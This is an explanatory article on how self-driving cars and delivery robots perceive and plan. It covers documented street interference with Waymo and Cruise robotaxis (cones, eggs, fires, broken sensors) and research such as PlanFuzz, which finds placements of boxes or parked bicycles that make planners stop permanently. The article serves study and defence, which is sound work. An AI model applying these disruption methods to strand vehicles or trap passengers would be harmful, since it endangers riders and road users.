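# Physical attacks on self-driving cars and delivery robots: decoys, altered objects and deliberate disruption

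## How does a driverless vehicle see, decide and ask for help?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck or smaller machine whose software steers, brakes and chooses a path. Someone can physically attack it without breaking into its software, by placing an object, altering a sign, projecting an image or standing in the way. The vehicle may then stop when it could safely continue, or misread the scene and act on the mistake. If enough vehicles stop or need help at the same time, a whole fleet loses service. These outcomes arise in different parts of the system, so a defence against one may not work against another.

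Much of the evidence concerns robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, ran 3,000 of them in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Suppose one of these cars turns into a narrow street where a delivery truck partly blocks the lane, with a few traffic cones around it. The car has to identify what is there and judge whether the remaining gap is wide enough. Then it can drive through, wait, or get advice.

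### From sensors to steering

Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units, 6 radars and an array of external microphones for its sixth-generation vehicle, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous driving with that generation. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and cameras record colour and texture. In the narrow street, the cameras record the orange of the cones and the lettering on the truck, the LiDAR returns points from the surfaces of both, and the radar gets a strong echo from the truck and almost none from the plastic cones. The sensors pass time-stamped images, point clouds and echoes to the next stage.

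Perception is the software that turns these readings into objects, signs and lanes. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a design in which two learned components do this. The fast one combines camera, LiDAR and radar readings into one estimate of the scene, a process called sensor fusion. The slower one is a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and handles scenes that need more interpretation. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the fast component breaks the scene into dozens of individual objects. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the outlet that this component is for situations where milliseconds matter, such as when an object appears from behind a parked car. For the blocked street, the output is in effect a list: a stationary truck, with its length,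 width and position; several cones; and a person near the truck's rear door.

The car also carries a prior map, a detailed stored record of lanes, kerbs, crossings, traffic lights and signs. The software can work out the car's position within its lane by matching sensor readings against the map. The map also supplies details that are hard to see in the moment, such as a lane boundary under worn paint, and gives the software a reason to doubt a sign that appears where none stood before. But the map doesn't include recent changes, so the car has to rely on its sensors for temporary things, such as a truck and cones that arrived that morning, and nearly everything an attacker can put into a street is temporary.

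A detector processes many frames a second and makes mistakes in some of them. Tracking software therefore links detections from one frame to the next and gives each object a continuing position, speed and heading. The software can then keep track of a cone while a passing cyclist hides it, and discard a reflection that appears only once. If a detector misses a particular cone in one frame out of ten, and the misses are independent, it will miss the cone in all five frames of about one in 100,000 sets of five consecutive frames. A misleading pattern placed on an object by an attacker removes that independence, because the pattern is present in every frame and the errors it causes tend to occur together.

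Briefly losing sight of something can matter a good deal, even when nobody blocks the view on purpose. One of two Waymo recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The planner is the software that decides whether to go, wait, turn or stop. It receives the tracked objects, predictions of where the moving ones will go, and the map. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes the three layers usual in industrial systems. Route planning picks the streets. Behavioural planning makes the high-level choice, such as keeping on, stopping or changing lane. Local planning turns that choice into a trajectory, a series of points for the car to follow.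 The control software then works the steering, accelerator and brakes to follow it. In the narrow street, the behavioural layer adds a safety margin around each obstacle and checks whether the space left beside the truck is wide enough for the car. If it isn't, the layer treats the lane as blocked.

Wan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that behavioural planners in industrial systems generally ran on hand-written logic. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, describes a newer design in which machine learning plays a larger part. Two perception components feed a "world decoder", which outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. Their output includes embeddings, long lists of numbers that summarise the scene and that an engineer cannot simply read as "truck" or "cone". Waymo (2026) says it has added a separate onboard safety system that monitors every trajectory the driving software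 proposes. This system can catch a bad path when the software has perceived the street correctly. If the software has misperceived the street and planned a path that would be reasonable had it been right, whether the safety system can catch the error depends on how much it relies on the same perception.

### Asking a person

If the software finds no gap it can rely on, the car can request remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer its questions or suggest what it should do. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a car encounters an odd arrangement of cones and asks which lane they are meant to close. The human agent sees live pictures from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car perceives, and can rewind the footage. The agent may mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a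 path for it to consider. Meanwhile, the car keeps processing the scene and may resolve the problem before an answer arrives.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies 14 questions about this practice, and they replied in February and March. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can give only information or advice, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The other companies' accounts are mostly similar. At May Mobility the onboard system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Motional's car stops and sends its own plan, which the agent approves or replaces. Waymo pointed to a recorded case in which its car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

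Tesla is the exception, as it wrote in its reply that its operators may take direct control as a last resort once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a narrower tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo told the senator that nobody had used the tool outside training.

The companies distinguish firmly between advising a vehicle and driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Koopman doubts this distinction and calls Waymo's assistants remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. An incident in Austin, Texas, gives his view some support. According to a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*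 (2026), an empty Waymo stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

An onboard veto works well when advice conflicts with something the car can measure, such as the cyclist. In Austin, the car had asked the agent for a fact it was unsure of, and it had little to check the answer against. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances. It raises the questions of whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether the agent saw outdated pictures. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, which the same office criticises,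 cannot explain the error.

The senator's office also collected the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and person:

| Company | One-way delay reported |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Median 150 milliseconds for US centres, 250 for centres abroad |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds; worst case 500 |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to person, 80 back |
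| Zoox | Worst case 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure |

The office cites research that found a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Differences of a fraction of a second matter little when a car is already stopped behind a truck. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the agent's time to look and answer, takes seconds on average. A wrong answer or a long wait for a free agent would do more harm than an extra tenth of a second in transmission.

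Outsiders can't easily judge how long that wait might be, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and a poor measure of performance, since the vast majority of requests are resolved before an agent replies. May Mobility objected that companies' numbers are not comparable. Motional did say that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. This suggests its cars have become better at getting around things like parked trucks, but it doesn't show how many requests they make in total. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, or one for roughly 43 cars, but without its request rate, outsiders can't work out how many blocked cars would occupy them all. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that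 a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 produced more requests than Waymo could handle.

When neither the software nor the agent finds a way forward, the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. A lost connection or a collision can also trigger this. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable link to the agent, and Aurora's trucks may pull off the freeway if nobody answers. Motional's car stays where it is, and the company may send someone out to it. Markey's office objects that all this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. On a narrow street with a truck across the lane, the car may have nowhere to go, so it stays in traffic until a person comes to drive it away. Stopping protects the passengers, but it also helps an attacker who wants to block the street.

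### Driver assistance, robotaxis and delivery robots

Many experiments on deceiving vehicles use ordinary cars with driver assistance, which steers, brakes or reads signs while a human remains responsible for driving. These cars weigh one and a half tonnes or more, travel at motorway speed and often sense the road ahead only with cameras and perhaps radar. If the car misreads a speed sign, an attentive driver can correct the error at once. A robotaxi is about as heavy and can be as fast. It usually has more kinds of sensor and a detailed map to check against, but its human backup takes seconds to respond and, at most companies, can only advise.

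Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry goods on pavements and crossings. They move at about walking pace, typically weigh tens of kilograms, and have less room and budget for sensors than cars do. When one gets stuck, a remote operator may drive it directly. A delivery robot can do far less harm in a collision than a car, but a passer-by can tip it over. Because of differences like these, a result from one kind of vehicle needs to be tested on another before it is assumed to apply there. A printed pattern that fools a camera in a driver-assistance system may fail against a robotaxi with LiDAR, and a robotaxi's caution around cones is weak evidence of how a delivery robot will behave on a pavement.

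### How a small change misleads a model

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned model produce a wrong output. A toy model shows how a change too small to notice can do this. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel brightness values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a stop sign scores +50. An attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by one brightness step out of 255 and brightens every other pixel by one step. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01, but all 10,000 together lower it by 100, to −50, so the model no longer outputs "stop sign". A person would see no difference between the two photographs. Real vision models are much more complicated, but they also combine many small contributions, and an attacker can shift many of them toward the wrong output at once.

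The designer in this example knew every weight, which is white-box access. An attacker with black-box access does not know the model's inner workings and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Almost everyone outside a robotaxi company is in that position. An attacker can try to get round this through black-box transfer, which means designing an example on a model whose workings are open and then using it on the closed one. This sometimes succeeds, because models that learned similar tasks from similar data often rely on similar features, but an example that fools one model may not fool another. On a street, a change of one brightness step would be lost in camera noise, so physical attacks need larger, visible patterns, which their designers optimise to work across different distances, angles and lighting.

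Some attacks work even when the vehicle perceives its surroundings correctly. Wan and colleagues studied semantic denial of service, in which the planner stops the vehicle or abandons a manoeuvre although the road is passable. A cardboard box beside the road can be enough to cause this. The car correctly identifies the box and its position, but the planner responds too cautiously.

### What an attacker may want

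| Aim | Stage exploited | What goes wrong | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a real sign or object (hiding attack) | Perception and tracking | The detector misses it for long enough that the planner never learns of it | A misread scene; the car may fail to stop |
| Make something appear (appearing attack) | Sensing, perception and tracking | A false sign or object enters the list that the planner receives | A misread scene, often with a needless halt |
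| Halt one vehicle | Planner | A real object leads the planner to treat a passable road as blocked | A halt |
| Exhaust a fleet | Remote assistance and roadside recovery | Requests and stranded cars outnumber the people who can deal with them | Loss of service |

One act can serve several of these aims. An altered speed-limit sign hides the true limit and shows a false one. A false obstacle may stop a car, which then sends a request for help, and enough of these requests at once occupy all the staff who answer them.

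All of these effects also occur with no attacker present. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November 2026, and that the state barred the company's robotaxis from its freeways the following week. This was a malfunction, meaning that the system failed in a scene no one had arranged to cause the failure. Waymo responded with its second recall of that November. According to the NTSB, a Waymo in Santa Monica braked but still struck a child, who reported minor injuries. That collision was an accident rather than an attack, because an attack requires a person who intends to produce the effect.

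Wan and colleagues make a similar distinction. The overcautious stops they study can happen naturally, but an adversary can cause them more often and at a chosen spot, such as the road in front of a fire station. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because sensor logs may record a cone and the stop but not who put the cone there or why. The number of stranded robotaxis is therefore a poor measure of how often people attack them.

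## What have people done to robotaxis on the street?

When a witness sees someone interfering with a robotaxi, or a camera records it, the cause of the stop is fairly clear. Most of the well-documented cases come from American cities where Waymo operates. People have put traffic cones on and around the cars, stood in front of them, covered or broken their sensors, and set them on fire. In nearly every case the car stood still, and none of these methods required knowledge of its software.

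### The cone protest of 2023

In early July 2023 an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video urging people to put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis. The group targeted Waymo and its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reported that the group called its campaign the "Week of Cone". The name referred to 13 July, when the California Public Utilities Commission was due to vote on letting both companies expand across the city. One member told the newsletter Disconnect that the idea came from Critical Mass, a group bicycle ride, where a few members had noticed a cone on one of the cars.

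KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one such stop. Two masked people ran into a busy street on a hill and set a cone on a driverless car. The car's side lights flashed orange, and it stayed still while the two left on electric bicycles. An Agence France-Presse reporter saw much the same thing at night, according to South China Morning Post's *San Francisco's race for robotaxis cleaves sharp divide over safety*. The next section discusses why a car's planner stops the trip because of a cone.

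KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that each car was stuck until a technician arrived to reset it. In the activists' experience, company crews could arrive in as little as 10 minutes, according to the local news site Mission Local, whose reporter went out with them one night. Many of the stops probably lasted longer. Within 45 minutes that night, the activists had stopped a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street.

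KSL TV counted "dozens" of stopped cars over two weeks. At the time, Cruise ran about 300 cars in the city at night and Waymo ran about 100 at any one time, so the protest could have stopped only a small share of them on a given evening. Cruise likewise told Taylor that the cones had little impact on its fleet.

Broke-Ass Stuart's *Safe Street Rebel* lists the group's three rules. An action should not put anyone in physical danger. Members should avoid occupied cars, because passengers might get angry, and cars on bus routes, because buses would have to steer around them. Neither KQED nor Taylor reports any injury from the cones.

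Safe Street Rebel argued that robotaxis block buses and emergency vehicles, add to traffic and carry out surveillance. More broadly, its members opposed cars of any kind and wanted the money and road space to go to public transport, walking and cycling. They also complained that companies were using the city as a testing ground and that regulators were not listening to residents. The cone was partly a joke. An organiser told NPR that disabling a car backed by billions of dollars of investment with an ordinary traffic cone made "a funny image that could captivate people".

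City officials shared at least one of these complaints. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, said her department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022 in which the vehicles ran over hoses, blocked fire engines and drove into active fire scenes.

Cruise replied that it gave free rides to late-night workers and had delivered over two million meals to people short of food. It said deliberate obstruction interfered with this work and risked congestion. In a sharper statement, quoted by Carscoops, Waymo called the practice vandalism, said the activists had misunderstood how its vehicles operate, and promised to report interference to the police. Both companies also said their cars were far safer than human drivers and had covered millions of driverless miles with no deaths or life-threatening injuries.

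Cruise's point about congestion is hard to answer, since a car with a cone on it blocks a lane just as a broken-down car does. The rule about bus routes only partly deals with that. The commission postponed its vote until 10 August, which the group took as a sign that the campaign was working, and then approved the expansion by three votes to one. The group's members kept coning cars afterwards.

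### Burned cars

On Saturday 10 February 2024, just before 9 pm, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown attacked an empty Waymo and set it on fire while onlookers cheered. The fire department put it out, and there were no reports of injuries, according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*. Fortune (2024) connected the fire with local resentment, recalling the cone protests and Cruise's loss of its licence the previous October, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. This background doesn't establish why anyone in that crowd lit the fire.

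During protests against federal immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people climbed on Waymos, smashed their windscreens and burned some of them out completely. They also damaged electric hire scooters. Aragon Research's *When Robotaxis Get Attacked* counted at least five Waymos attacked downtown and mentioned slashed tyres and spray paint. Fortune (2025) reported that no riders or Waymo employees were hurt. The Los Angeles police told people to stay away from the area because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride, which endanger firefighters and anyone else nearby.

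The protesters were objecting to the immigration raids, and the cars may have been attacked mainly because they were there. A robotaxi is an easy target in a crowd because it has no driver who could move it away or be hurt. Clips of the burning cars spread widely online and became some of the best-known images of the protests.

### The Denver eggings

In the autumn of 2026, a man in Denver revived the use of cones against robotaxis. Waymo opened its service there in September, and within weeks the man, who had a beard and ponytail and appeared to be in his mid-40s, began trapping its cars. He would stop his silver Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, take cones from the boot and set them around the car so that it could not move. Then he threw eggs at it, sometimes without leaving his seat.

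A Waymo investigator told a Denver detective that the company had "approximately 30 recorded incidents" involving one man suspected of egging its cars, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, which draws on the local outlets Denverite and the Denver Post. A police report stated that Waymo was pursuing charges in seven of them. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, which relays the New York Times, adds that Waymo had authorised its investigators to report those seven to the police. The larger figure is Waymo's own count, as recorded by the police, and headlines that say "more than 30" slightly overstate it. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes that the man egged Waymos seven times in October alone. These may be the same seven incidents, but Tangermann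 doesn't connect the two figures.

It is unclear how long each car stood there. The man sometimes drove off and left the cones in place, so some cars must have stayed boxed in after he had gone. At least one car had a passenger, Jeff Hunley, who was on his way to the Union Station neighbourhood and filmed the incident on his phone. He said he was "more shocked than scared" and felt safe inside, and he doubted the man had noticed him.

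Waymo took each car egged in Denver out of service for cleaning and put the total cost at about $2,000, or about $67 for each of the 30 incidents, not counting missed fares. The district attorney's office called the egging a civil matter rather than a crime, largely because the eggs did no permanent damage. Waymo disagreed, saying that vandalism of any kind is unacceptable. As of 3 December, the man throwing the eggs had not been publicly identified or charged, but officials were still looking for a legal way to stop him, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

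He has given no reason for what he does. The Corolla is registered to a company that leases cars to drivers for the ride-hailing firm Lyft, and Jalopnik treats this as an explanation, since a Lyft driver stands to lose fares to Waymo. That is a plausible guess, but Tangermann more cautiously calls the motive hazy.

People had thrown eggs at robotaxis before. *Waymo endures accidents and harassment in Chandler*, an Ahwatukee Foothills News account of police reports up to the middle of 2021, describes someone egging several Waymos in Chandler, Arizona, within days of another person throwing an ice cream cone at one. The Denver case stands out for its persistence, because one person with a car, a few cones and some eggs stopped vehicles from a fleet of just over 100 about 30 times in under three months.

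### Covered and broken sensors

On a Saturday night in February 2024, a week before the Chinatown fire, a person on foot tried to cover the sensors of a Waymo in San Francisco as its traffic light turned green. Robert Moreno and his husband were inside. *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024) reports that the car did not move and that the couple tapped the support button and spoke to Waymo's staff. The person walked away some minutes later. Nobody was hurt, and the motive is unknown.

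Scott Moura, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, compared blocking a car's sensors to blindfolding a driver, which leaves the driver unable to move. The comparison is sound if a sensor is really blocked, but the presence of a person right beside this car may have been enough to keep it stopped. The story doesn't make clear how much of any sensor the person covered.

In August 2025, the San Francisco District Attorney charged a man named Walker Reed Quinn over more violent damage. Prosecutors allege that he broke the top sensor and a windscreen wiper on one Waymo near Sixth Street and Mission Street, less than half an hour after damaging another car's tyres and side mirror. On 11 August, they say, he shouted incoherently at a Waymo with a passenger inside, stamped on its windscreen about five times, then jumped on it with both feet until it caved in.

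### Attacks with riders inside

Safe Street Rebel told its followers to leave occupied cars alone, but other people have attacked cars with passengers inside, and some have harassed the passengers. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) reports that in September 2024 men blocked a robotaxi carrying a woman on her own and tried to get her phone number. Later that month a group spray-painted the windows of a car on Mission Street while passengers sat inside. In a lawsuit, Waymo accused a San Francisco resident of slashing tyres on 19 of its cars over three days in June 2024, at times with passengers on board. Waymo put the damage at nearly $22,000.

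In January 2026, a man attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop, who works in technology, and two other passengers through San Francisco. The man crossed in front of the car, doubled back and started screaming at them. He punched the windows and tried to lift the car. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), he shouted that he wanted to kill the three of them for giving money to a robot. The car did not move during the attack, which lasted about six minutes, and Fulop said the passengers "felt helpless."

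Attackers seldom state a motive as plainly as this man did. A taxi driver could have driven away from him, but a robotaxi stops when a person is close to it. This protects pedestrians, and it also lets anyone standing beside the car keep it and its passengers from leaving.

A worse attack happened in San Francisco that spring, but it became widely known only in July. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates it to 9 May 2026. Sherman Watson's Waymo had stopped at a traffic light in the Marina District late at night when two vandals attacked it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) relays Watson's account from the San Francisco Chronicle. Watson was in the front passenger seat when the windscreen shattered, and he thought his life was in danger. For about 10 minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. Waymo's remote assistants normally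 give a car guidance rather than drive it, so a quicker response might not have got him away while the attackers were so close.

At about 1:35 pm on Saturday 11 July, a shirtless man climbed onto a Waymo at Sunset Boulevard and Edgemont Street in East Hollywood, Los Angeles. Bystanders filmed him lounging on its shattered windscreen, then standing on the roof, pulling out components and shouting at the roof sensor. According to IBTimes Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*, traffic on Sunset stopped until officers pulled him off and arrested him on suspicion of vandalism. Two days later it was still unclear why he did it or whether anyone had been in the car.

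Waymo advises riders to stay inside during an attack unless they urgently need to get out, and says this is often the safest thing to do. It told Moreno that it works closely with the police and keeps a team nearby to help. The advice came late for Moreno and his husband, who had not known whether it was safer to leave. He said they could have run if they had been on foot, but in the car "we literally had no control". Even so, he blamed the city's problems and not Waymo. Hunley's calm in Denver suggests that the advice works well enough when people throw eggs. It is much less comforting for a passenger whose windscreen is giving way, and neither Fulop nor Watson could make the car leave.

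### How often does this happen?

Nobody publishes a count of deliberate interference per mile or per trip. In 2024 a Waymo spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard that such events were "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips, but gave no number. The figures that do exist count different things:

| Place and period | Count | Where the figure comes from | What it includes |
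|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler, two years to late 2018 | Nearly two dozen | Police reports | Slashed tyres, thrown rocks, threats with weapons |
| Chandler, 18 months to mid-2021 | At least 20 | Police reports | Harassment and ordinary crashes together |
| San Francisco, two weeks in July 2023 | Dozens | News reporting | Cones on empty cars |
| Denver, September to November 2026 | About 30 | Waymo, through a police report | One man's cones and eggs |

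The earliest figure comes from Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* seems to count the same attacks but places them all in a single year. The Chandler reports are more useful for understanding motives. A man who waved a handgun at a Waymo and its human operator cited the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in nearby Tempe in March 2018. Police warned another man, Erik O'Polka, after several reports that he had tried to run Waymo vans off the road. He and his wife said one of the vans had nearly hit their 10-year-old son. Fear of the cars seems to have mattered more to these people than lost work.

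Police counts also depend on which incidents the company chooses to report. In Chandler, Waymo's operators often asked police not to prosecute, and a manager once showed an officer pictures of a car swerving at a van but would not let him keep them. Waymo denied that it was avoiding bad publicity and said it reported incidents it considered dangerous. By October 2025 it had taken a firmer public position, and its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana spoke of working with law enforcement to pursue the people responsible (O'Kane (2025), *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism*). Yet in Denver a year later, the company reported only seven of about 30 incidents to the police, and the rest became public only because its investigator mentioned them.

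Cases with good video also get far more attention. A burning car or a man on a roof in Hollywood reaches the news within hours, while a car that waits 15 minutes behind a cone on a side street probably doesn't. Footage from the cars' cameras would fill many of these gaps, but Waymo holds it. The company refused to give Watson the footage of the attack on him, saying he had no proper legal grounds for the request.

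Waymo publishes its mileage, which had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. Crash rates are little help in measuring deliberate interference, because someone can egg a stationary car without causing a crash. Nothing made public so far rules out either 1,000 or 10,000 incidents of deliberate interference over those miles, which would be one in about 271,000 miles or one in about 27,000.

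Even a complete count of incidents could mislead, because a few people can be responsible for many of them. One man was behind all 30 or so incidents in Denver, and Waymo alleges in a lawsuit that one woman slashed tyres on 19 cars. A single resident who turned against the cars could double a city's total in a month, even if nobody else's opinion of them had changed.

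## Why does a vehicle stop for a cone or a box it could safely pass?

A car can easily push a traffic cone aside, but cones kept robotaxis from moving in San Francisco in 2023 and in Denver in 2026. The cars may have perceived the scene correctly and stayed still because their planning software followed a rule to wait rather than take a risk.

A car with a cone on its bonnet probably stops because of a minimum clearance rule. Planners reject any path that passes too close to an object, and a cone resting on the car stays just as close whichever way the car moves, so no path is acceptable. This is an inference from how planners generally work, because robotaxi companies keep their own rules private. In Denver, cones surrounded the car, so it could not leave without hitting one.

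Wan and colleagues describe a passenger's video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than 10 minutes beside cones that were not blocking its road. The car called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come out. The screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspected that the planner was at fault, though they found no official account of the cause.

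### PlanFuzz

Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz, a program that developers with access to a planner's source code can use to find such stops before a vehicle goes into service. They assumed an attacker who cannot tamper with the vehicle's software or sensors and can only add ordinary objects or road users to the street, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, a normally driven car or a person on the pavement. They excluded objects placed directly in the vehicle's path, since a planner should stop for those. They suggest commercial rivalry and political or financial gain as possible motives for an attack.

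An automatic search needs some way to tell an excessive stop from a sensible one. A collision is easy to define, but excessive caution isn't. Wan and colleagues' answer is the planning invariant, a condition under which the vehicle should not give up what it is doing. Each invariant names a driving situation, sets limits on the objects nearby, and states what the vehicle should then do. On a single-lane road, for example, the vehicle should keep driving if:

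- every stationary object lies wholly outside the lane;
- every other vehicle is following behind or keeping to the opposite lane;
- every pedestrian is off the road and not heading towards it.

If all these conditions hold and the planner still stops the vehicle, the planner has broken the invariant. Wan and colleagues derived the limits from common driving norms, such as those in California's driver handbook. They covered eight situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking.

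PlanFuzz takes a recorded moment of simulated driving, adds objects at random, and moves any that break the limits to a permitted place. It then runs the planner, keeps the arrangements that came closest to causing a stop, alters them and tries again. The planner's output is usually just "go" or "stop", and most changes to a box's position leave it at "go", so the output alone is a poor guide to which arrangement came closest. PlanFuzz instead uses the comparisons inside the planner's code to measure closeness. If the planner compares the free width of the lane with the width of the car, a change that cuts the free width from 2.6 to 2.3 metres counts as progress, even though the car still drives on.

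With this guidance, PlanFuzz found a weakness in 46 seconds on average. Random sampling under the same limits took about 4.5 times as long. A standard fuzzer, a program that feeds altered inputs to software to look for faults, found nothing in 24 hours.

PlanFuzz gives the planner the true type, size and position of every object, so the stops it finds cannot come from perception errors. Everyday objects can also cause perception errors. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) describes an attack that rearranges bins, billboards and greenery until the driving software misperceives the scene and breaks a traffic law.

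Wan and colleagues tested three planners. Two came from versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and the third from Autoware.AI 1.14.0, another open-source system. They found nine weaknesses, seven of which could cause a permanent stop:

| Driving situation | Software | What sets it off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
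| Changing lane | Apollo | A car following behind | Lane change abandoned; destination possibly never reached |
| Using the opposite lane to pass a stopped vehicle | Apollo | Another vehicle or object in front of the stopped one | Permanent stop |
| Using the opposite lane to pass a stopped vehicle | Apollo | Stationary objects off the road | Permanent stop |
| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
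| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Crossing at a stop sign | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Cars driving in the lanes on either side | Emergency stop |

Only one of the nine, involving objects off the road while the car passes a stopped vehicle, looked like a coding mistake. The other eight came from overcautious margins or poor rules for guessing what others intend to do. For example, at a stop sign, Apollo kept a list of the vehicles and bicycles that had arrived first and waited for each to leave. It counted any bicycle within 5 metres of a lane as being in that lane, although even motorway lanes are only about 3.6 metres wide. Apollo could therefore add a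 bicycle parked on the verge to its list and wait indefinitely for it to leave.

Wan and colleagues ran Autoware's complete software in a simulator, where the car stopped about 10 metres before two boxes beside an empty lane. It was still there half an hour later, and the code showed that it would never move off. They then marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a real car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and recorded LiDAR data while driving a Lincoln MKZ past them. When Autoware processed the recordings, it detected both objects correctly and planned a stop in every frame. This is good evidence that the fault appears with real sensor data. But a person was driving, so it was not a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's own actions change what it senses next. The evidence that the stop is permanent comes from the simulator and the code.

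### The lane check as arithmetic

The lane-following fault in Apollo 5.0 arose from how the planner calculated a lane's usable width. The planner kept a buffer of 0.4 metres from every stationary object, so when objects were level with both edges of a lane, it subtracted 0.8 metres from the lane's width. If the remaining width was less than 2.11 metres, the figure it used for the car's width, it treated the lane as blocked.

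As an illustration, take a lane 2.8 metres wide with a box level with each edge:

- With a buffer of 0.4 metres, the counted space is 2.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.0 metres. This is less than 2.11, so the car stops.
- With a buffer of 0.2 metres, the counted space is 2.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 2.4 metres. This is more than 2.11, so the car drives on.

The lane is the same in both cases, and the car fits. Driving down the middle, it would have about 34 centimetres to spare on each side, but the first rule requires 40. Wan and colleagues give the example of a 2.7-metre lane, the minimum for an American city street, which has 1.9 metres of usable width under that rule. Autoware was stricter and required 1.2 metres on each side of the car, so the 3.5-metre lane in the car park had only 1.1 metres of usable width.

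Halving the buffer leaves less room for error, since the planner may choose a path only 20 centimetres from a box. Suppose perception places the edge of the box 15 centimetres too far away and the car drifts 10 centimetres towards it. The gap is then 25 centimetres smaller than planned, so a car that planned for 40 centimetres still clears the box by 15, but one that planned for 20 hits it. If the buffer is a fixed number in the code, the reduction also applies on every other road and at every speed. Wan and colleagues warn against simply loosening the settings, because developers may have tuned the existing ones for safety.

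### Apollo and other planners after 2022

These results are for software that is now several years old. Wan and colleagues confirmed that the Apollo 5.0 faults were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, tested version 7.0 in a simulator and found that the software could still get stuck. Their 20,635 test cases produced 520 hazardous behaviours, including collisions, and they traced these behaviours to 15 causes.

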